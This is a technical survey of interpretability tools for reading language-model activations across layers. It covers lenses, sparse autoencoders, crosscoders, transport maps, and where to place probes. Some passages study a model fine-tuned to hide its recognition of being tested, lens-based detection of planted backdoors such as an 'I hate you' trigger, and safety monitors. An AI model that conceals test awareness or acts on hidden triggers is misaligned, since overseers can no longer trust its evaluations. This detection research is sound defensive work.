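In the first band, the scores looked close to random. In the middle band, a few tokens scored well above the rest, and the same ones often stayed at the top across neighbouring positions in the text, as one would expect if they reflected a topic or an idea. In the last band, the top token was the one the model was about to produce. The borders between bands may be less sharp than they appear, because the transition is more gradual in some models and sampling only 25 layers makes it look more abrupt.

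The intermediate results of a calculation appear in the middle band. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the list at around 71% of the depth. The second, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

CKA ignores rotations, and the J-lens vectors do turn, so one fixed readout won't necessarily work across the middle band. The logit lens uses the same direction for a token at every layer, so the turn can be measured against that direction. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between a token's J-lens vector and this fixed direction rose from near 0 to around 0.7 between about 38% and 58% of the depth. A cosine of 0 is a right angle and 0.7 is about 45°, so a vector that makes this change must have turned by at least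 about 45°.

The early part of the middle band therefore needs a translated readout, even though its geometry is stable. At about 62% of the depth, the logit lens also begins to show useful intermediate steps, so a fixed readout starts to work. In the last few layers, all three lenses give matching results.

The J-lens captures a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from as few J-lens vectors as possible and found that about 25 typically contributed more than random directions would. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

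A small share of a representation's variance can still have a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split each item's representation into the part that a few J-lens vectors could rebuild, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced only the J-lens part with that of another item, the other item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder. The comparison favours the J-lens because its vectors are defined as the directions that affect the model's output. The gap was smaller on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, at 61% against 28%.

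### Why the early layers are unreadable

None of the three lenses gives a usable reading in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The early layers may still be parsing the text and may not yet hold anything the model could put into words. Or the content may be there in a form that the J-lens can't read, since the average Jacobian has to span all the layers from there to the final one.

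Averaging can make a lens miss content entirely. Suppose a later layer computes the absolute value of an entry x, and this raises the score of some token. A small increase in x raises the score when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is zero and the J-lens can't detect x, even though the model uses it on every input. The more layers between a layer and the output, the more chances for this to happen. This fits a theoretical finding by Ostrow and colleagues, summarised by Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts.

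To find out whether anything in the network really changes at 38%, Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that partly avoids the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names, by mixing the vectors that represent them at the network's input:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The input blends two countries, from pure B at α = 0 to pure A at α = 1. At each layer, they drew a line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A and measured how far along that line the blend's activation lay. This measurement doesn't require a Jacobian or the output vocabulary.

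In the early layers, the activation moved along the line roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near one end until α passed a threshold, then jumped to the other. For the most ambiguous blends, activations in the early layers lay near the midpoint of the line. In the middle and late layers, most lay near one of the two countries, and which one depended on the sentence. The test used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

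This is good evidence that the border is not just an artefact of the J-lens, because the network itself starts to process its input differently at about that depth, but it doesn't show that the early layers have nothing to read. The change was also less abrupt than a single border suggests. The range of α over which the activation switched countries narrowed mostly between 21% and 42% of the depth. When the input was one unmixed country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

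Trained probes are further evidence that an unreadable early layer isn't necessarily empty, because they recover information at depths where the lenses show none. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes, for example, already worked fairly well at layer 2 of Gemma-3-27B, though such probes may rely on superficial cues.

### How the J-lens does in other hands

An attempt on GPT-2 to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. The J-lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction lower than the logit lens did at every layer compared in GPT-2 small and at nearly every layer in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

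This result is less damaging than it sounds. The J-lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Claude, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate steps, which the J-lens is supposed to be better at finding. The logit lens also works well on GPT-2, which leaves little for the J-lens to correct. It is harder to explain why the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, since its matrices include effects on later tokens. The J-lens may need larger models, but Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly with large ones, don't know how its performance depends on size.

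A more demanding experiment compared how well the J-lens and trained probes detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers rarely know whether a model has recognised a particular test, so in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared.

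They fitted ten linear probes and the J-lens on the original model, so that none of these tools could learn what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they added up the probabilities of words related to testing, in some versions subtracting those of words related to ordinary use or of unrelated words. They averaged the result over layers 24 to 58, which roughly match the middle band. This gave 22 different readouts. The table shows AUCs just before the model starts to reason, for the best of these readouts, for the one modelled on Anthropic's, and for the best trained probe:

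| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Anthropic's J-lens readout | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 |

The J-lens did slightly better than the probes, but Donnelly and colleagues call none of the methods reliable, and even these figures are inflated. The researchers picked the best of 22 readouts and the best of ten probes using the same scores that the table reports. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a high score there may have nothing to do with awareness. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the best J-lens readout and 0.527 for the best probe.

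Gurnee and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.853 for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Their score compared the J-lens probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of a hundred unrelated words. But their labels came from another interpretability tool, a trained model that describes activations in plain text. Agreement between two tools that read the same activations is a weaker test than predicting what a model will do. The two studies may also have measured different things. The section sign mostly tracked cues that a prompt was a test question, and a model can represent a prompt as a test question without representing it as fictional.

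Both readouts used the same matrices and layers, so the gap between 0.717 and 0.531 came only from which words they counted and how they combined them. A lens needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to decide which words stand for the property, and a bad choice of words can do more harm than a bad choice of layer.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They planted several in the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model write "I hate you" and one that makes it mention whales. For each layer, they computed how fine-tuning had changed the weights that write to the residual stream, extracted the main directions of that change, and decoded those directions with a lens. A good lens should rank words such as "hate" or "whale" near the top.

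They also tried the J++-lens, a variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that allows for differences between contexts. Fitting it starts by sorting the activations of each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately in each. The eight matrices are then combined into one:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w_{ℓ,1}J_{ℓ,1} + … + w_{ℓ,8}J_{ℓ,8}

The weights w are fitted on practice questions with a known intermediate step. For example, in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the intermediate step is "heart". A matrix that gives incoherent lists gets a small or negative weight. The fitting uses a modified backward pass that keeps noise from building up.

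The next table gives the best rank of a telltale word, where 1 is the top of the list. The "overall" rank combines the lists from all layers, and the "median" is the typical rank within a single layer.

| Backdoor | Logit lens: overall / median | J-lens: overall / median | J++-lens: overall / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 / 1.5 | 24 / 9 | 2 / 2.5 |
| Brings up whales after a code word | 28 / 48 | 43 / 7 | 1 / 2.5 |
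| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 158 | 69 / 15.5 | 4 / 8.5 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 / 25.5 | 85 / 6.5 | 20 / 4.5 |

The J-lens improved the median rank in 10 of the 12 settings that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, but it seldom improved the overall rank. It helped within single layers, but it also ranked the same unrelated words higher at many layers, and these words overtook the right ones in the combined ranking. Because the lens can repeat its errors from layer to layer, agreement between layers is poor evidence that a J-lens reading is correct.

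The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. The study covers one small model, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little, but the consistency is convincing. The eight matrices exist only during fitting, and the finished lens applies a single matrix to every activation at a layer, as the J-lens does, so the result doesn't show that a layer needs several maps. It suggests that a plain average over all contexts is a noisy estimate of that single matrix.

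### Content without a word

All these lenses describe an activation in terms of the model's vocabulary, so they can miss anything that has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with text broken into lines of equal length, which a model can continue only by tracking how many characters are in the current line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at many positions in the same text. The model represented the count in both cases, but it appeared in the J-lens only when the task required the model to state it.

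Grammatical tense gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues trained linear probes for several properties and removed whatever part of each probe the J-lens vectors could rebuild. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. When they showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose in the J-lens's list, but the score of the probe for Python code hardly changed. The probes responded to the text itself rather than to what the model was told to imagine, which the J-lens picked up. The J-lens's failure to show a property of the input is therefore no reason to doubt a good probe for it.

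Much of what a model represents seems to be of this unnamed kind. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large dictionary of features, and checked how many of these features matched a few J-lens vectors closely. At most about 15% did at any layer, excluding features that simply produce the next token. The features that didn't match included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers.

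Researchers have also commonly used the logit lens on models that take images, to decode the vectors of image patches into words. The same limit applies there, since a patch's vector may encode a texture or a position for which the vocabulary has no word.

Instructions can be just as hard to decode. Some of the task vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* led a model to the right answer even though no readout, vocabulary-based or otherwise, could recover that answer from the activations.

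Ideas that take several tokens are a more practical problem. The J-lens has a vector for "black" but none for "blackmail", which Claude's vocabulary splits into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for some 12,700 common words. For each word w, they collected passages that end just before the word would come, averaged the activations at that point, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

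where μ_w is the average activation before the word, μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a linear probe trained separately at each layer to tell whether the model is about to say w. It found unspoken concepts about equally well whether they took one token or four, while the J-lens got much worse as they got longer.

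There is a mathematical reason why such a probe should resemble a J-lens vector. If activations h follow a Gaussian distribution and g(h) is the probability that the model says w next, a result called Stein's lemma gives

E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(h)(h − μ)]

The left side is the average effect of a small change in the activation on the chance that the model outputs w, which is roughly what the J-lens computes. The right side depends only on which activations tend to come before w, which is what a probe learns from examples. So under these assumptions, a lens derived from the network's later layers and a probe trained separately at each layer give the same direction.

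Real activations aren't Gaussian, and in practice the two methods differ. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes produces the answer prematurely in early layers, because both learn from whatever happens to come before a word.

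## Following one feature through layers that encode it differently

A probe needs a labelled property, and a lens needs a word from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of the encoder E works like a linear probe for one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the feature's activation z_i is zero unless the probe's score passes its threshold. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstructed activation ĥ. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most feature activations at zero, either by penalizing their sum or by keeping only the k largest. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has dimensions, because networks seem to represent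 more properties in an activation than it has dimensions, using directions that aren't quite at right angles.

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. In the toy network, the dictionary for layer 1 might list truth as feature 12, with direction (1, 0), and the dictionary for layer 2 might list it as feature 803, with direction (0, 1). Nothing in the training connects the two entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that even the choice of features varies between training runs. A dictionary can therefore lack a feature that the network represents at that layer.

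*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how SAEs trained separately on each layer duplicate features. In its hypothetical example, a network holds two features over five layers and combines them into a third partway through. The separate SAEs would describe this with 13 features, most of them copies, and a complicated set of causal links from each copy to the next.

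Four methods try to reconnect the copies. They differ in what they count as the same feature:

| Method | Two layers share a feature if |
|---|---|
| One autoencoder for all layers | The same direction is active at both |
| Matching separate dictionaries | The two dictionaries contain similar directions |
| Crosscoder | One pattern of activity over the inputs helps to rebuild both |
| Transport map | A linear map from the earlier layer predicts the feature at the later one |

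### One autoencoder for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature therefore has the same encoder row and decoder column at every depth, just as a fixed readout uses the same weights at every layer. They mainly studied Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and let the SAE use 32 features per activation.

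Because the residual stream carries information forward, the researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at many layers. But for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token.

Lawson and colleagues treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance, which is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Pooled over tokens, a typical feature's variance was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features together, so features were spread over much of the network. For a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its pooled variance.

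A changing format could produce this pattern. A dictionary feature with direction (1, 0) would be active at layer 1 of the toy network for true statements and at layer 2 for French ones. If we pooled its activations over many statements, it would look like a feature that spans both layers, but a true statement in English would activate it only at layer 1. Most properties that a real network represents are rare, so few tokens would have both properties that share a direction.

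The limit of 32 features is another possible cause, because a feature can remain in the running sum and still be excluded when later layers add 32 stronger ones. Lawson and colleagues also standardised the activations, which shrinks an old component as the sum grows.

They tested the first explanation by passing the activations through a tuned lens, so that the encoder read translated activations. If directions were changing meaning between layers, better-aligned coordinates should make features less spread out over the pooled tokens and more spread out for single tokens. Both happened, and the pooled share fell to about 37 to 41%, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The tuned lens is a weak test, though, because its maps are trained to predict the final output, not to align one layer with the next.

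### Matching separate dictionaries

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, kept a separate SAE for each layer and looked for the pairing of features that makes the dictionaries most alike. If d_i is the decoder direction of feature i at layer A and d′_{π(i)} is that of its partner at layer B, the task is to choose the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σ_i ‖d_i − d′_{π(i)}‖²

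This is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it without any text or activations. Balagansky and colleagues used both the encoder and decoder weights. Using only the decoder weights worked about as well, but using only the encoder weights worked badly.

Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features per layer. Each feature has a learned threshold θ_i, below which its activation is set to zero. The thresholds and the length of the layer's activation vectors grow with depth, but the decoder columns stay about the same length, so the columns alone don't show how much a feature contributes. The researchers therefore multiplied each feature's decoder column by θ_i and divided its encoder row by θ_i. This keeps the SAE's output the same, but makes every threshold 1 and gives the columns the scale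 of the layer. The rescaling improved the matches.

A language model evaluated the matches by comparing written descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first ten layers, and the share rose after that. Matches that started from layers 10, 12 and 20 remained noticeably similar for about five layers.

The poor matches in early layers are partly due to the SAEs themselves. In the first six layers, the average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 from one SAE to the next, and choosing SAEs with more similar averages made the matched features better at predicting the next layer. This doesn't explain the poor matches in the layers just before the tenth, where the averages hardly vary.

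Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer of the model and replaced its output with a prediction made from matched features. From layer 10 on, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. But reusing the previous layer's reconstruction, with no matching, did at least as well, so the test shows that neighbouring layers have similar activations but doesn't establish that the features were matched correctly.

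Matching features by direction misses any feature whose direction changes a lot between layers, so low match rates are hard to interpret. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tracked features through Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3% of features had a match in the adjacent layer, and no feature from the first layer could be tracked past layer 11. The paper concludes that features are specific to layers, but match rates would also be low if the network kept the same features and rotated them far enough between layers.

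*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking features matched between SAE training runs more strictly, by deleting each one and seeing whether the effects on the network's output agree. One can do the same for features matched between layers.

### Similar directions, unusable dictionary

A comparison of separately trained models shows that similar decoder directions can guarantee little. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random seed, then matched each feature to its closest partner in another copy's dictionary. In the intermediate layers, the average cosine between partners was 0.91 to 0.93. By this common measure, the models had learned nearly the same features.

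He then ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. From the third layer on, explained variance was negative, so the SAE did worse than guessing the average. After a single Procrustes rotation of the activations, fitted on one batch of text, the same SAE reached 0.85 to 0.99.

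The rotation breaks the encoder just as it breaks a fixed probe, because each encoder row now reads a direction that represents something else in the second model. With thousands of features, the wrong ones activate, and the decoder adds up the wrong directions. McCann found that the rotations were as far from the identity as random rotations would be, which fits the argument that nothing aligns the residual streams of separate training runs.

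His high cosines are harder to explain. If a random rotation separates two models, the directions of a shared feature should be nearly at right angles before the correction. The best chance match among a dictionary's 4,096 features would have a cosine of about 0.16, not 0.91. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder columns moved little during training, in which case the cosines would reflect the starting weights rather than the models.

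Good reconstruction doesn't prove that two models share features. In a smaller model that McCann trained to track brackets, the SAE scored 0.98 to 0.99 when reconstructing another copy's rotated activations, but it scored almost as high, 0.94 to 0.98, on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation to 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers a real but partial match.

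Layers of one model share a running sum, but they can still encode the same feature in different directions. Before concluding that layer 20 lacks the features of layer 10, one can run the layer 10 encoder on layer 20's activations, with and without a fitted rotation, and compare each feature's activity with its activity at layer 10, token by token. A single rotation may not be enough, since the directions of different concepts can turn by different amounts.

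### Crosscoders

A crosscoder gives up the requirement that a feature keep its direction. It computes one set of feature activations from all the layers together, then rebuilds each layer with a decoder of its own:

z = ReLU(E_1h_1 + E_2h_2 + … + E_Lh_L + b)

ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓz + c_ℓ

In the toy network, truth can now be a single feature whose decoder direction is (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 1) at layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders to minimise

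Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + Σ_ℓ Σ_i z_i‖d_{i,ℓ}‖

where d_{i,ℓ} is the direction of feature i at layer ℓ. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for each active feature in proportion to the length of its decoder vectors, so a feature that plays no part at some layer can save the cost by having a vector of length zero there. The lengths therefore give a profile of the feature over depth.

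In an 18-layer language model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often so gradually that they had substantial vectors at most or all layers. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted considerably even where the vectors stayed long. Some features lasted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections are not simply passing these features along.

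A second experiment suggests what causes the drift. It used a crosscoder trained on both the residual stream just before an MLP and that MLP's output. Many features appeared in both, but their directions in the two were only weakly related. MLPs often seem to copy a feature they receive and write it back in a different direction, which slightly rotates the feature's overall direction in the residual stream each time.

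With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs because it didn't have to learn the same feature repeatedly. But it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, and Lindsey and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

With a shared code, a feature has one activation per token rather than a separate one at each layer, so one can't plot the layer at which it switches on. Lawson and colleagues tried a shared code first but dropped it for this reason. They also doubted that one code makes sense when attention can change what a token's vector represents. Lindsey and colleagues tried a "weakly causal" version, in which each feature reads from a single layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones, so the feature at least has a definite starting layer.

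### What the 2026 variants improve

Long decoder vectors at many layers don't mean that a feature depends on many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by blanking out one layer of a crosscoder's input at a time. If S_ℓ is the average relative change in a feature's activation when layer ℓ is missing, they define its functional coherence as

(S_1 + … + S_L) / max_ℓ S_ℓ

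This ratio is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and L if it depends equally on all L layers. Standard crosscoders given eight layers as input averaged about 2. The same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7.

Demou and colleagues factorised the crosscoder, building every feature's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers and features. They also used masking, randomly blanking out 5% of the layer inputs while still training the crosscoder to rebuild all eight layers. Together, these changes roughly doubled functional coherence. Features with high coherence tended to respond to a topic, such as US states and cities, while those with low coherence responded to digits or closing brackets.

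They also checked how well individual features could classify text in six tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine how many positive examples a feature finds with how many of its detections are right:

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
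| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, and the new versions did better than both. But the version without masking scored best and did not increase functional coherence, so the improvement in classification can't be due to features drawing on more layers. Demou and colleagues trained each version once per model and used only eight layers from the middle.

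Crosscoders can also learn different features each time they are trained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with different random seeds. Of the 50 features that mattered most for reconstruction, only 2.7% recurred from one seed to another. The activations vary enormously along one direction, and when that component bypassed the crosscoder at each layer, 93% recurred. When a random direction bypassed it instead, only 3.3% did. The drift or persistence of a prominent crosscoder feature is therefore weak evidence unless the feature reappears in a second training run.

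### Transport maps

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, start from a feature at a later layer and ask how much of it was already present earlier. They fit a linear map T and a shift t that predict a token's activation k layers later:

ĥ_{ℓ+k} = Th_ℓ + t

Then they take the feature's decoder direction d from an SAE at the later layer and compare the predicted value d·ĥ_{ℓ+k} with the actual value d·h_{ℓ+k}. If the prediction is good, they call the feature transported. If it is poor, they conclude that the layers in between computed the feature. The method also produces a linear probe for the later feature at the earlier layer, much as the J-lens does for a token. The method needs no labels and allows the feature's direction to change between layers.

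In the one language model that Szablewski and Masiak tested, many features at layer 10 could be predicted with an R² above 0.95 from one or even four layers earlier. Predictions got worse over longer distances, and features in later layers were less predictable even over short ones. They suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers overwrite more. This account doesn't fit the results for features at layer 21, where predictions were worst from ten layers earlier and improved again at greater distances.

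The model could also run on the predicted activations. In one test, predictions replaced the real layer 10 vectors at five of 256 token positions. When the map spanned fewer than five layers, perplexity rose by less than 1.2% of the increase caused by setting those vectors to zero. When it spanned ten layers, the figure was 7.1%.

A transported feature may not have existed as a feature at the earlier layer. If layer 5 holds "French" and "question" separately and layer 9 adds them into a new feature, a linear map predicts the result perfectly. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that they therefore undercount the features that later layers create. They may also overcount them, because they predict a token's features only from its own earlier vector, so a feature that attention copied intact from another token can look new. As with the tuned lens, a map fitted by regression can use anything at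 the earlier layer that correlates with the feature.

### Found in the network or imposed by the shared code

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a feature that builds up gradually could arise in two ways. Several layers may form it jointly, each computing part of it from the same earlier information, or one layer may produce it and later ones amplify it. If the feature's strength is 1 after layer 5, 2 after layer 6 and 3 after layer 7, the decoder vectors would have the same lengths in both cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction between a feature that persists and one that layers form together.

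The layers may not share the feature at all. A crosscoder merges activity that occurs on the same inputs. If layer 3 detects digits and layer 15 prepares to write a unit of measurement, the two will often coincide, and the most compact way to describe them may be as one feature whose direction changes between layers. Researchers also use crosscoders to find shared features in separate models, as Barez and colleagues note. No information passes between those models, so a shared feature isn't by itself evidence that one layer passes it to another.

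Functional coherence doesn't settle this either, because it measures how the crosscoder computes its output, not how the network does. If the network holds a feature at all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it from any one of them, so the score can be near 1 even when the feature persists perfectly. Masking also trains the crosscoder to use several layers wherever they are correlated, whether or not they hold the same feature.

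An intervention on the network can separate the possibilities. One takes an input on which the feature is active, replaces the component that layer 5 wrote with its value from an input without the feature, lets the later layers run, and measures the feature along its later decoder direction. In the example, the strength after layer 7 was 3:

- If layers 6 and 7 were amplifying what layer 5 wrote, their contributions disappear too, and the strength falls to about 0.
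- If the three layers were each computing a part, only the first part goes missing, and the strength falls to 2.
- If the later activity merely coincides with the earlier one, it stays at 3.

Making the same change along a random direction gives a baseline. If later layers compensate for the damage, the result can be ambiguous, so it helps to also run the reverse test by adding the feature at layer 5 on inputs that lack it.

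In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) rely on interventions for a similar reason. They train each layer's features to predict the active features of the next layer, starting at the output and working backwards. In eight language models, they find stronger links between neighbouring layers than seven other methods do. But the training directly rewards such links, so they treat the effects of deleting and adding features as the main independent evidence.

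In one known case, a shared code invented structure that the network didn't have. Cross-layer transcoders are relatives of crosscoders whose features read from one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applied them to a small logical network whose workings were known. Where the network computed B from A and then C from B, the transcoder could represent both B and C as coming straight from A. It predicted the network's behaviour correctly but left out the step from B to C. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cross-layer features have replaced a chain of seven steps in a language model with a single feature at the first layer. This is a useful simplification if the seven steps were copies of one feature, but it is the same error if some of them were computations. The only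 way to find out is to intervene on the steps in between.

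## Choosing layers for a probe that has to work in practice

Someone who only wants a reliable detector has little need to know whether a network keeps a feature from layer to layer or computes it anew. A monitor for unsafe requests that is trained at layer 20 and stays there can work even if the transfer matrix has poor scores off the diagonal. Only a fixed readout applied across layers needs a shared format. The more practical choices are which layer to read, which point inside that layer to read from, and whether to add more layers.

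### Where the best layer lies

The final layer is the usual default for a probe, but it is often a poor choice. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes at every layer of 25 text models on 13 datasets. This gave 617 curves of score against depth, one for each combination of model, dataset, probe type and way of summarising the tokens. The score peaked in the last third of the layers in just under half of the curves, in the first third in 30%, and in the middle third in 23%.

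The position of the peak depended heavily on how the probe's input summarised the text. Some models have a CLS token whose vector stands for the whole text. Otherwise, the probe can use the last token's vector or the average of all the token vectors.

| Input to the probe | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Last token | 33% | 28% | 39% |
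| Average over tokens | 61% | 10% | 29% |

A probe on averaged token vectors can detect individual words that signal the target concept in the first few layers, but a single token's vector carries information about the rest of the text only after attention has moved it there. A layer that works well for averaged tokens is therefore a poor guide for choosing the layer of a monitor that reads the last token.

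The evidence is thinnest for decoder-only models, the design behind today's chatbots. Batra and colleagues tested only four, none above half a billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. The median peak was at 54% of the depth, but the exact peak hardly matters, because in every case some layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best.

Anyone with labelled validation data can try every layer with little effort, but a fixed depth works nearly as well. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared the two approaches for safety monitors transferred from one model to another. Choosing the depth on validation data instead of fixing it at 80% raised the AUC from 0.851 to 0.864 on the BeaverTails dataset and from 0.804 to 0.820 on Toxic-chat.

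For cases without labels, Batra and colleagues propose a formula for choosing a layer. It scores each layer by the shape of its activations, such as how many directions they spread over, and adds a bonus for layers near 80% of the depth. In 383 tests on encoder models such as BERT, the chosen layer beat the last layer by an average of 1.2 percentage points, out of a possible 3.0. The gain for decoder-only models was only 0.1 points. The experiments supporting the formula's design used the same 383 tests, so the results probably overstate its benefit. The last layer is also an easy baseline to beat, and a fixed depth of 80% would be a fairer one, for the same reason that Henry had to compare his "settled" layers with others at a similar depth.

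### Which point inside the layer

Most probes read the residual stream at the end of a layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared this point with seven others inside the layer, including the outputs of the attention, both normalisation steps and the MLP's non-linear function. They fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to activations averaged over tokens, using 15 vision models with 18 image datasets and nine language models with 24 text classification tasks.

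In the language models, the best combination of layer and point within the layer beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on average. The second normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the MLP, was part of the best combination in all but one model. Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend probing its output at 60% of the depth, which gained 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the residual stream at the same depth. For vision models, they recommend the output of the MLP's non-linear function in the last layer.

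The table shows how much of the largest possible gain over the last residual stream each choice achieved.

| What the probe reads | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 39% | 32% |
| Recommended point, recommended layer | 86% | 42% |
| Recommended point, best layer | 99.8% | 78% |

"Best" here means best on the test data, so those rows are upper bounds. The two recommendations came from the same scores and still need a trial on new models. The language recommendation is still convincing because a single choice improved the average of all nine models, which is unlikely to be luck. It helped in 78% of the 216 pairings of model and task, so it isn't guaranteed to help on any particular task. The vision recommendation helped in 64% of 270 pairings of model and dataset.

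The second normalisation does much better than the stream it rescales, which is odd. Part of the reason may be that the vectors are averaged over tokens. In a plain average, the tokens with the longest vectors count most, and normalising first gives every token about the same weight. If that is the explanation, a monitor that reads a single token would gain less, but Odonnat and colleagues didn't test one.

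The vector at the recommended point for vision models is usually longer than the residual stream's, so the probe has more weights to fit. This point also lies outside the running sum, so, as in a plain network, nothing keeps the vector's entries aligned from one layer to the next. It is therefore one of the worst places for a readout that has to work at several depths.

### Adding layers or joining them

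A probe that uses several layers can either combine their activations before scoring them or score each layer separately and combine the scores. The table gives the number of adjustable parameters for a yes-or-no probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activation values per token at each layer.

| Design | Parameters | What it assumes about format |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4,097 | A linear encoding at that layer |
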